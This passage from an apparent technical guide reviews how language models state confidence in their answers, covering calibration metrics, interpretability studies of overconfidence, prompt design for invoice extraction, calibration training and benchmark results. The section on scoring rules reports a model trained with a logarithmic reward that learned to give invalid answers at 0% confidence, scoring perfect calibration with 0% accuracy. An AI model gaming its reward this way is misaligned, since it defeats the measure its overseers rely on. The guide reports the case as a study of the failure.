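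They also corrected the ratings by steering each one towards the accuracy that the first probe estimated. On mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral. The improvement came from the probe's estimate, which the steered rating only repeated. A firm with access to the model's activations could show that estimate directly.

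### Components that push ratings up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of high confidence ratings on wrong answers. They had two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, answer factual questions and rate each answer from 0 to 99.

In one example, the model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and measured how strongly the network favoured high confidence ratings over low ones. They kept the cases in which the correct answer sharply reduced this preference, and traced the change to individual components of the network.

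A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components in each model removed 74 to 79% of that preference. Eight of the ten most important components in Qwen on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the two other sets. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the search again found important components in the middle and late layers.

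To test whether these components respond to truth, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen. The correct answer had reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points on the paper's scale. A plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", reduced it by 7.7 points, and an absurd one, "board game", by 8.7. The components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is true.

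The rating may still depend partly on whether the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the top components were completely different. A network can contain both a signal that tracks correctness and a general push towards high numbers. Its ratings would then be too high on average but still somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as Gemma's roughly were.

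### Whether the repaired ratings still find errors

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten most important components, either by steering their activations away from overconfidence or by replacing those activations with an average. The table compares the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with a constant guess.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.570 | 0.495 |
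| Moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Stronger steering | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Components overwritten | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Constant 20%, if 20% of answers are right | 0 | 0.160 |

An ECE of 0.018 is nearly perfect, but a low ECE doesn't establish that the overwritten ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. If a share *a* of the answers is right, giving every answer a confidence of *a* produces a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). If Llama's accuracy was about 20%, that score would be about 0.16, and the overwritten ratings, which scored 0.161, were no better than printing "20%" next to every answer. If its accuracy was 30%, the constant would score 0.21, and the lower score of 0.161 would show that the ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones.

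A comparison within the table doesn't need that assumption. Going from moderate steering to overwriting lowered the ECE but raised the Brier score on the same questions. This suggests that the ratings became better calibrated by moving closer together, and became less useful for finding errors. An AUROC for the repaired ratings would show this directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

The result is clearer for Qwen on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen got 62.5% of them right, so rating every answer at 62.5% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.234. Its original ratings scored 0.310, and the best repair lowered the score to 0.263, which is still worse than using the constant rating.

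Overconfidence can also be reduced without access to the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues used half of the Llama answers to fit a simple curve that converts raw ratings into observed accuracy. On the other half, the converted ratings had an ECE of 0.008, lower than with any of the internal repairs. The researchers don't claim that their repairs outperform this kind of conversion, since their aim was to find the cause of the overconfidence. But a rising curve leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, so the converted ratings are no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

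### Whether models act on their confidence

A rating is more likely to reflect something inside the model if it predicts what the model does in a different task. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four possible answers, to Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and two larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

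In the first round, the models had to answer each question, and they rated each answer in a separate prompt. In the second round, they could decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. In all four models, the first-round ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the token probabilities of the answers and the difficulty of the questions. Ratings and token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each improved the prediction. As in the trivia experiments, the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

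The researchers could test for cause and effect only in Gemma, because the test required access to the model's activations. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. The researchers derived the steering direction from the probabilities of the answer options, not from stated ratings. The experiment therefore shows that an internal confidence signal drives the decision to decline, but the evidence linking stated ratings to that decision is correlational.

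A model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. It declined more questions than it had originally gotten wrong, so it could have avoided every error by choosing better which ones to decline.

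In a further round, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o declined more often as the percentage rose, but it didn't follow the threshold exactly. When its confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. In the researchers' statistical model, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers reworded the instruction. A firm that puts "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" in its prompt will probably get a more cautious model, but it can't assume that the model applies a 90% threshold.

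These experiments also bear on the idea that models contain a much better estimate of their accuracy than the one they state. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before each answer to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was at most 0.59, no better than the 0.62 from token probabilities. For these questions, the model apparently had no better estimate, at least at that point in the text. Miao and Ungar had more success, perhaps because their main example was mathematics, where the problem itself often shows how hard it is.

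### What would make the rating a measurement

Any measuring instrument needs a dependable link to the quantity it measures and a check against known values. In a glass thermometer, the liquid expands as it gets warmer, and somebody has marked the scale by comparing it with known temperatures. The marks would be useless if the liquid didn't respond to heat, and without them the liquid would show which of two rooms is warmer but not by how many degrees.

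Stated confidence is linked to correctness in the models that researchers have examined, but it isn't very dependable. Kumaran and colleagues collected two ratings from Gemma for each question, one with the rating instructions before the question and one with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. Gemma always produced its most probable output, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The components that push ratings up whether or not the answer is right add further error.

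A chatbot's rating doesn't come already checked against known values, so somebody has to do the check. Vandeventer and colleagues call a model's stated uncertainty calibrated if it "has the frequency interpretation it claims". A rating of "high" on an invoice total doesn't specify a frequency, so it can't be tested this way until the supplier says how often totals marked "high" should be right.

A confidence rating can be useful even if its calibration has to come from outside the language model, just as a thermometer is useful though its scale comes from outside. Vandeventer and colleagues regard the need for outside calibration as a defect. Their objection does apply to ratings that nobody has checked, which include many of those in current products.

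A supplier with a good check on the confidence ratings does not need to fully understand how the model produces them. Understanding this is useful mainly for anticipating when the check may stop being valid, for instance after the supplier moves the confidence field in front of the answer or switches to another model.

The research on models' internals is also narrow. It covers models with publicly available weights and 3 to 27 billion parameters, which mostly gave short answers to factual or mathematical questions. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether small changes in the wording of the rating instructions change the result. Outsiders can't run experiments on the internals of the large commercial models behind many products because they have no access to the activations.

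None of these papers traces how a model rates its confidence in values it copies from a document. In the trivia experiments, the model answered from what it had learned in training, and the signal after the answer seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question. An invoice total misread from a poor scan may also fit the question well, so it is unknown whether the clerk's green label would still change to "medium".

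## Getting a rating: scale, prompt and training

A supplier who rents a commercial model can decide which ratings the model chooses from, how the prompt defines them and when the model has to give one, but can't see or change the model's activations. A team that can fine-tune a model (continue its training on the team's own examples) can also train it to rate its answers better.

### What low, medium and high leave open

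A prompt that only asks for low, medium or high confidence doesn't define how often an answer marked "high" should be right. The supplier may mean 99 times in 100, while the client would accept 90. The prompt also doesn't specify what the rating is about. A total can be legible and still be the wrong amount, so "high" could refer to how clear the print is rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The labels might also be relative. In a batch of bad scans, "high" might only mean that this scan is better than the others.

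A scale with few labels also produces many ties. If a model scores ten invoice totals from 0 to 100 and the software converts those scores to "high" (80 or more), "medium" (50 to 79) or "low" (below 50), at least four totals will share a label.

| Totals | Scores from 0 to 100 | The same scores as labels |
|---|---|---|
| Six right | 98, 96, 93, 91, 85, 70 | five "high", one "medium" |
| Four wrong | 92, 88, 65, 40 | two "high", one "medium", one "low" |

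Pairing each right total with each wrong one gives 24 pairs. With the numbers, the right total has the higher score in 19 pairs, an AUROC of 0.79. With the labels, it has the higher label in only 11 pairs and ties in another 11, which lowers the AUROC to 0.69. To catch all four errors, a clerk would have to check the seven totals scored below 93 if using the numbers, but all ten totals if using the labels.

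Merging scores does this damage only if the finer differences are informative. If the model chose randomly between 88 and 96, labeling both "high" would lose nothing on average.

### Whether more levels help

An early comparison found little difference between confidence ratings given in words and in numbers. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) had three now-outdated models label political texts and rate each label, either from 0 to 100 or as no, low, medium, high or absolute confidence. They measured how quickly a person would find the errors by checking the lowest ratings first, on a scale where random checking scores about 50. Word ratings averaged 55.6 and numeric ratings 55.0. GPT-4o did better with numbers (63 against 60), while the oldest model, Flan UL2, did better with words.

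Wang and colleagues compared scales on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, after using a method described below to train it to give calibrated ratings. They trained it on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and other tasks, such as factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Scale | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, maths | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.736 | 0.642 | 0.177 | 0.241 |
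| 0 to 9 | 0.790 | 0.670 | 0.147 | 0.263 |
| 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.818 | 0.687 | 0.141 | 0.328 |

A scale with three confidence labels was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, and ten levels closed more than half of the gap to the best scale. Very fine steps added almost nothing. In a version with an extra training stage, AUROC on mathematics was 0.861 with steps of 0.05 and 0.863 with steps of 0.01. The finer scales had larger calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, so the scale that best separated right from wrong answers didn't give the most accurate percentages.

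Ten confidence classes are a reasonable compromise for a supplier who wants the chatbot to rate its confidence in words. A prompt can give a percentage range for each of ten phrases, such as those Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma.

A supplier who converts ratings to percentages needs to be careful, because the result depends on the formula. To compare scales of different lengths, *Rescaling confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026) converts a rating *c* to (*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest points on the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 then becomes 75%, though many readers would take "4 out of 5" as 80%, and neither figure is a measured accuracy.

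### Ratings bunch on a few values

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 levels, but models use very few of them. Working at Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify texts and rate its confidence in each class (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*). On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the model used only eight different ratings, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Across four sets of texts, the five most common values made up 92% of its ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and so did both models with reasoning switched on.

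Because the ratings bunch at a few values, a firm has few review thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, it could set aside the 23.6% of texts with the lowest ratings and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, it would have to move to the next available threshold and set aside 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer scores from the token probabilities of the rating's digits. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Their score is the average over all possible digits in each position:

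$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.80, 8 with 0.15 and 7 with 0.05, and the units digit is 5 with 0.7, 0 with 0.2 and 8 with 0.1. The tens digits contribute 87.5 and the units digits 4.3, so the "95" becomes 91.8. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation because the interface returns units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit the model actually wrote. The formula also cannot represent a three-digit 100, so a scale that stops at 99 is safer.

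On SST-2, digit weighting produced 630 different scores instead of eight, and the firm could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the texts. To compare methods, Merdjanovska and colleagues plot accuracy on the remaining texts against the share set aside and measure the area under the curve. Averaged over the four sets, digit weighting raised this area from 0.713 to 0.736. The AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed. The method mainly gives a firm more thresholds to choose from, and the ranking of right and wrong answers stays much the same.

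This method also needs an interface that returns token probabilities, and many don't. A supplier without access to them can ask the model for its two most likely answers, with a rating for each, and use the rating of the better answer. In the same tests, this cost about a third more than asking for a plain rating. It had the best AUROC (0.689) and ECE (0.202) of all the methods compared, but its ratings were just as bunched together.

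When reading such comparisons, it helps to check how the researchers drew the curve. A firm can't select a point between two available thresholds, so the curve should move in steps. Joining the points with straight lines credits a method with results that nobody could obtain. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched from lines to steps, the score for agreement among four sampled runs fell from 0.808 to 0.683, which moved that method from first place to last.

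### Hedging words, refusals and numbers

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself by writing "it might be" or "I don't know". Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared such phrases with numeric ratings in Qwen3-4B, using short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 150 puzzles the text ruled out two boxes, so the answer was certain. In the other 300 it ruled out only one, so the right response was to express uncertainty.

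The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain puzzles when it completed a sentence about where the object was, and in 27% when it could answer "I don't know". When it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave almost everything a 5 and wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of the uncertain puzzles.

The comparison puts numerical ratings at some disadvantage because the prompt made the model write its rating without writing an answer first. The model was also small and had its reasoning mode switched off, and the researchers note that larger models and written reasoning reduce overconfidence. The scoring wasn't the problem, since only a 5 counted as certain and even a 4 would have counted as a correct expression of uncertainty.

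A second experiment suggests that the numeric rating was hard to change. The researchers amplified 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the hedging test and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" test, but only 1 of 241 in the numeric test. On those numeric errors, the model had already given a rating of 5 an average probability of 0.95. If an invoice states no total, the prompt should let the model answer "not found", because a supplier shouldn't rely on it to mark an invented amount "low".

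Hedging phrases are harder to use as a scale. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the answers containing each phrase were right. For example, when GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" on one set of yes-or-no questions, it was right 20 times out of 31, or 65%. They did this for seven models on seven sets of questions, then tested whether these percentages held for new questions.

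The phrases' meanings were fairly reliable within the same set, with an average ECE of 0.082. When the researchers applied a phrase's meaning to a different set, the error rose to 0.177. Numeric ratings taken at face value had an error of 0.166, but comparing this with the within-set result favours the phrases, since only they had the benefit of checked examples.

Even the ranking of the phrases by accuracy changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. A phrase that marked a model's better answers on one set could mark its worse ones on another. A phrase's accuracy mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on each set. "Fairly certain" therefore meant something close to "about as reliable as this model usually is on such questions", and a clerk learns little from it about the particular answer.

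*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) repeated the exercise with 13 mostly newer models and 11 sets of questions. It compared each phrase with how consistent the model's repeated answers were, so the results don't show whether the answers were right. GPT-5's phrases differed from its consistency by 0.11 on average within a set of questions and by 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12.

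The order of the phrases looked much more stable than in the earlier work, largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges seems to be a more stable signal than which hedge it picks. Ratings such as "high" and "medium" are also words, so a supplier should expect their accuracy to shift when the documents change.

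### A prompt that defines its labels

The prompt below keeps the three labels that clients ask for but gives each one a share of correct answers that somebody can check.

```
Extract the total amount payable, including tax, from the attached invoice.

Return these fields in this order:
evidence: the words and figures that support the total, copied exactly
other_amounts: any other amount that could be the total, or "none"
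total: the amount as a number, or "not found"
confidence: high, medium or low

The total is correct if it matches the amount a careful clerk would enter from the original invoice. "Not found" is correct if the invoice states no total.

Choose the label by estimating how many of 100 answers like this one
would be correct:
high: 98 or more
medium: 80 to 97
low: fewer than 80
```

The three ranges are examples, and a supplier should choose them according to how serious an error would be. Putting ranges in the prompt doesn't make the ratings accurate, because the model has no record of its past totals to consult. The supplier should therefore test whether at least 98 of every 100 totals marked "high" are right. If only 91 are, the supplier should report 91% to the client.

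The confidence field comes last, so the model copies the evidence and lists any competing amounts before it rates the total. The prompt leaves out the review threshold, although AWS suggests including it, so that the supplier can change the threshold without editing the prompt.

If nearly every total is rated "high", the supplier can split the top range, for example into "99 or more" and "95 to 98". This helps only if totals in the higher range are right more often than those in the lower one.

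### When to ask

Asking for the rating in the same response, after the answer, is cheapest because it adds only a few tokens. A separate call has to send the document again, but it lets the supplier word the question differently or ask another model.

The evidence on whether a second call helps is thin. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer factual questions and write a confidence. They then queried it again to get P(True), the measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 39.7%, but the ECE barely improved, from 0.357 to 0.340. The first confidence was a written rating and the second was a token probability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second call.

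In a separate call, the software can present the total as the model's own earlier answer or as a value that somebody else entered. The second wording may do little to make the model more critical if the push towards high ratings depends on whether the model would have given that answer itself. The closest evidence comes from the answers that Zhao and colleagues swapped. In the cases they had selected, a plausible wrong answer weakened the push about as much as the correct one did. A supplier can test both wordings on the same checked invoices. It can also use a different model, which is less likely to favour the first model's answers.

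The remaining choice is whether to ask for the rating before, during or after the reasoning. A rating given beforehand is only a forecast, but it can save money if the software uses it to decide whether to run an expensive model.

Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama to rate its confidence after answering and another to insert a marker during its reasoning wherever that reasoning seemed unreliable. Either signal could trigger a search for supporting documents, after which the model answered again. Using the confidence rating, the system got 41.6% of the questions exactly right and searched on 48.1% of them. Using the marker, it got 40.9% right but searched on 61.4%. Without this training, Llama given the same confidence prompt searched on only 13.1% and got 21.8% right.

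A rating at the end is the natural choice for deciding whether a clerk should look at a finished total. A marker of doubt during the reasoning is useful when the system can act on it immediately, such as by fetching the purchase order.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honest ratings

A team that fine-tunes a model needs a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating. Suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states a confidence *p*. With *y* again standing for the outcome, the expected Brier penalty is:

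$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[(p-y)^2\right] &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\
&= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)
\end{aligned}$$

The rating affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for a rating of 70% and 0.30 for a rating of 100%.

Some sensible-looking penalties don't work. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% would give only 0.30. Training would then push the model towards full confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

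Damani, Puri and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), built the squared penalty into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, software gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. The RLCR reward is:

$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

A right answer scores 1 at 100% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 at 0%. A model that states its true chance *q* of being right scores *q*² on average, so being right more often always raises its average score, as does rating itself honestly.

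That last property depends on the choice of penalty. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how this can reward deliberately wrong answers. Under a logarithmic version of the reward, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average. If it instead gave an answer that is certainly wrong and stated 0%, it would earn 0.

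Damani and colleagues showed this on a toy task. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, which is perfect, but its accuracy was 0%. The model trained with the squared penalty got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. A vendor who advertises a trained model's calibration should therefore publish its accuracy too.

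In *ConfTuner* (2025), Li, Xiong and colleagues use the squared penalty without reinforcement learning. They apply it directly to the probabilities that the model assigns to each confidence level, and prove that the resulting score is still proper.

### What training has achieved

One of the clearest successes is Llama-3-8B, which Guo and colleagues trained with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, the same reward as RLCR. Before training, the model stated an average confidence of 86.9% and got 34.5% of the questions right, an overconfidence gap of +0.523. Afterwards it stated 40.3% and got 35.8% right, a gap of +0.045. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant rating of 35.8% would have scored 0.230, so training did more than lower the ratings to the average accuracy.

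The improvement was uneven. In a separate test on five sets of factual questions, the trained model's ECE ranged from 0.033 to 0.211. It was highest on trivia, the easiest set, where training had turned overconfidence into underconfidence. The model got 68.4% of those questions right, but its stated confidence averaged only about 48%. The rating scale also mattered. When the model was trained with the same reward but gave whole-number ratings, 25.5% of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 50%, compared with 3.0% when it gave decimals.

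Bad training data can make ratings worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would answer a trivia question correctly. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and turned the number of correct answers into a target rating between 5% and 95%. His preregistered plan limited training to questions where the most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

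The plan failed, lowering AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule had removed nearly every question with a low target, so almost all the training examples paired an answer with high confidence, and the model learned to write a high number every time.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. This raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The trained model almost always wrote 5% or 95%. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. The ratings are badly off as percentages, but as two labels they separate right answers from wrong ones better than many finer scales do. The fix wasn't part of the registered plan and still lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

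A firm that wants to train a model on its own invoices should keep the misread totals in the training set. The firm can teach the model to give them low confidence ratings without teaching it to reproduce them.

### Why ratings stay bunched after training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the ratings it writes, so if it almost never writes "40%", it rarely gets rewarded for doing so. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

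They express this as a formula. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the model writes rating *i*, *uᵢ* the expected reward for that rating and *J* the average reward over all ratings. Training changes the score η*ᵢ*, from which the network computes π*ᵢ*, in proportion to:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

In training, a rating that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving gets at most a thousandth of the full reinforcement, however good it would have been. The model can still improve its average calibration by shifting between the few high ratings it already uses. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

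Their remedy, called CalibSFT, is ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers and give each answer a target rating halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. They select equal numbers of examples for every target so that the model gets used to writing the whole range of ratings. The model learns ratings from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

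### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Wang and colleagues used only mathematics for training, so their other tests show how well the ratings work on other subjects. Each figure is an average over eight sets of questions.

| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, maths | Brier, maths | AUROC, other tasks | Brier, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
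| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Some of RLCR's gain carried over to the other tasks, where it raised the AUROC by about 0.04, compared with 0.10 on mathematics, while accuracy fell from 45.4% to 44.0%. But a constant rating of 44% would have had a Brier score of about 0.25, better than RLCR's 0.31. The ratings did slightly better than a constant on these unfamiliar tasks only with the additional CalibSFT stage. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the untrained model's AUROC on them to 0.61.

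Cacioli's repaired model also improved on exam questions it hadn't trained on, but only from an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy on them rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which better ratings don't easily explain. The training had also changed the format of the answers, and the scoring software couldn't read most of the control model's answers, so the comparison is confounded. Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner's training carries over to other ways of expressing confidence, but leave open how far it extends to more complex conversations.

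The same recipe can affect another model differently. When Guo and colleagues applied their reward to Qwen2.5-7B, its ECE fell to 0.039, mostly because the model gave low ratings. Only 21.1% of its answers were right, so a model that rated nearly every answer as doubtful would also have been well calibrated.

When a firm trains a model on its own checked invoices, the test documents at first resemble the training ones, which is the favourable case. That changes when a new supplier uses a different layout or the firm adds contracts to the system. The trained ratings may still sort those documents somewhat better than untrained ratings would, but the firm needs to check the percentages again, as it would with an untrained model.

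## How well stated ratings predict correct answers

Most suppliers don't train their own model and depend on the confidence ratings that a commercial chatbot gives when asked. How well these ratings predict correct answers varies a great deal with the model and the kind of question.

### Two findings from 2023

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chatbots stated was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. In another evaluation from that year, five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 Chat, were overconfident when they stated their confidence. Better prompts and repeated sampling reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than a model's probabilities and still be too high.

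Tian and colleagues tested five chatbots on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Developers had tuned these chatbots on human feedback, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. The researchers suspected that this tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, and in Llama 2 it generally did. They couldn't see most of the chatbots' token probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer instead. The popular claim that stated confidence beats token probabilities therefore comes mostly from a comparison with repeated answers.

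The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the chatbots.

| Questions | GPT-3.5, repeated answers | GPT-3.5, stated | GPT-4, repeated answers | GPT-4, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| Science exams | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.445 | 0.350 |

Stated confidence has the lower error in every row, but an error of 0.350 is still very large. Tian and colleagues compared two signals with each other, while the second evaluation compared stated confidence with accuracy. Their findings are compatible because stated confidence can have a lower error than a poor alternative and still be far too high.

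The advantage of stated confidence also depended on the chatbot. On the science questions, Claude 1's error was higher with stated confidence (0.265) than with repeated answers (0.216). Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped more than any other change to the prompt. It lowered GPT-4's error from 0.201 to 0.056 on science and from 0.350 to 0.198 on misconceptions. Writing out reasoning before the rating didn't help.

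The second evaluation also measured discrimination, which was poor. In one comparison, methods that used only the model's written output reached an AUROC of 0.522, and methods with access to its internals reached 0.605. Larger models did better, but every method performed poorly on tasks that needed professional knowledge.

### Why easy questions flatter a rating

Suppose a model states either 95% or 60% confidence in every invoice total. It states 95% for 98 of every 100 correct totals and for 90 of every 100 wrong ones, regardless of document quality. A supplier tests it on 1,000 clean PDFs and 1,000 poor scans.

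| Documents | Totals right | Right among those rated 95% | Wrong totals rated 95% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean PDFs | 950 | 931 of 976 (95%) | 45 of 50 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Poor scans | 600 | 588 of 948 (62%) | 360 of 400 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

On the clean PDFs, a rating of 95% is almost exactly right, and the supplier could truthfully advertise an ECE of 0.01. But the model rates correct and incorrect totals the same way in both rows, giving its top rating to nine out of ten errors in each.

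Something similar happens with real models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.1% of MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions correctly, but only 34.4% of the questions on a much harder exam. A constant rating of 95% would almost match its accuracy on the first and be about 61 percentage points too high on the second.

### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, the harder exam, has 2,500 academic questions that experts wrote after models came close to perfect scores on older tests. Models are prompted to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the exam, found that every model tested was poorly calibrated.

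Scale AI, a data company that publishes the exam's leaderboard, computes calibration error from the stated confidence. It uses a root-mean-square version, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models had a calibration error above 70% in September 2025. Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, include lower values for the strongest models. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

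| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

A model's average confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and its RMS calibration error, because the RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The sum equals the model's accuracy if it is perfectly calibrated, and if an overconfident model gives every answer the same rating, the sum equals that rating.

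All eight sums lie between 80 and 96, and the most accurate model has the highest. This pattern would appear if all the models gave similarly high ratings and the better ones simply answered more questions correctly. The sums don't prove this, since they only limit the average rating. But a fall in calibration error from 80% to 50% doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at recognising its mistakes.

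Errors in the exam's answer key probably inflate these figures somewhat. An investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error.

Calibration error includes underconfidence as well as overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

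### Exam questions of ordinary difficulty

On questions that models mostly get right, the main issue is whether their ratings are lower for the few wrong answers. The largest recent collection of evidence is Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). In March and April 2026, he gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. He asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without written reasoning.

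The average AUROC was about 0.70, but individual models ranged from 0.498 to 0.806. Some of the accuracies below come from Cacioli's counts for questions that two models shared.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 0.806 |
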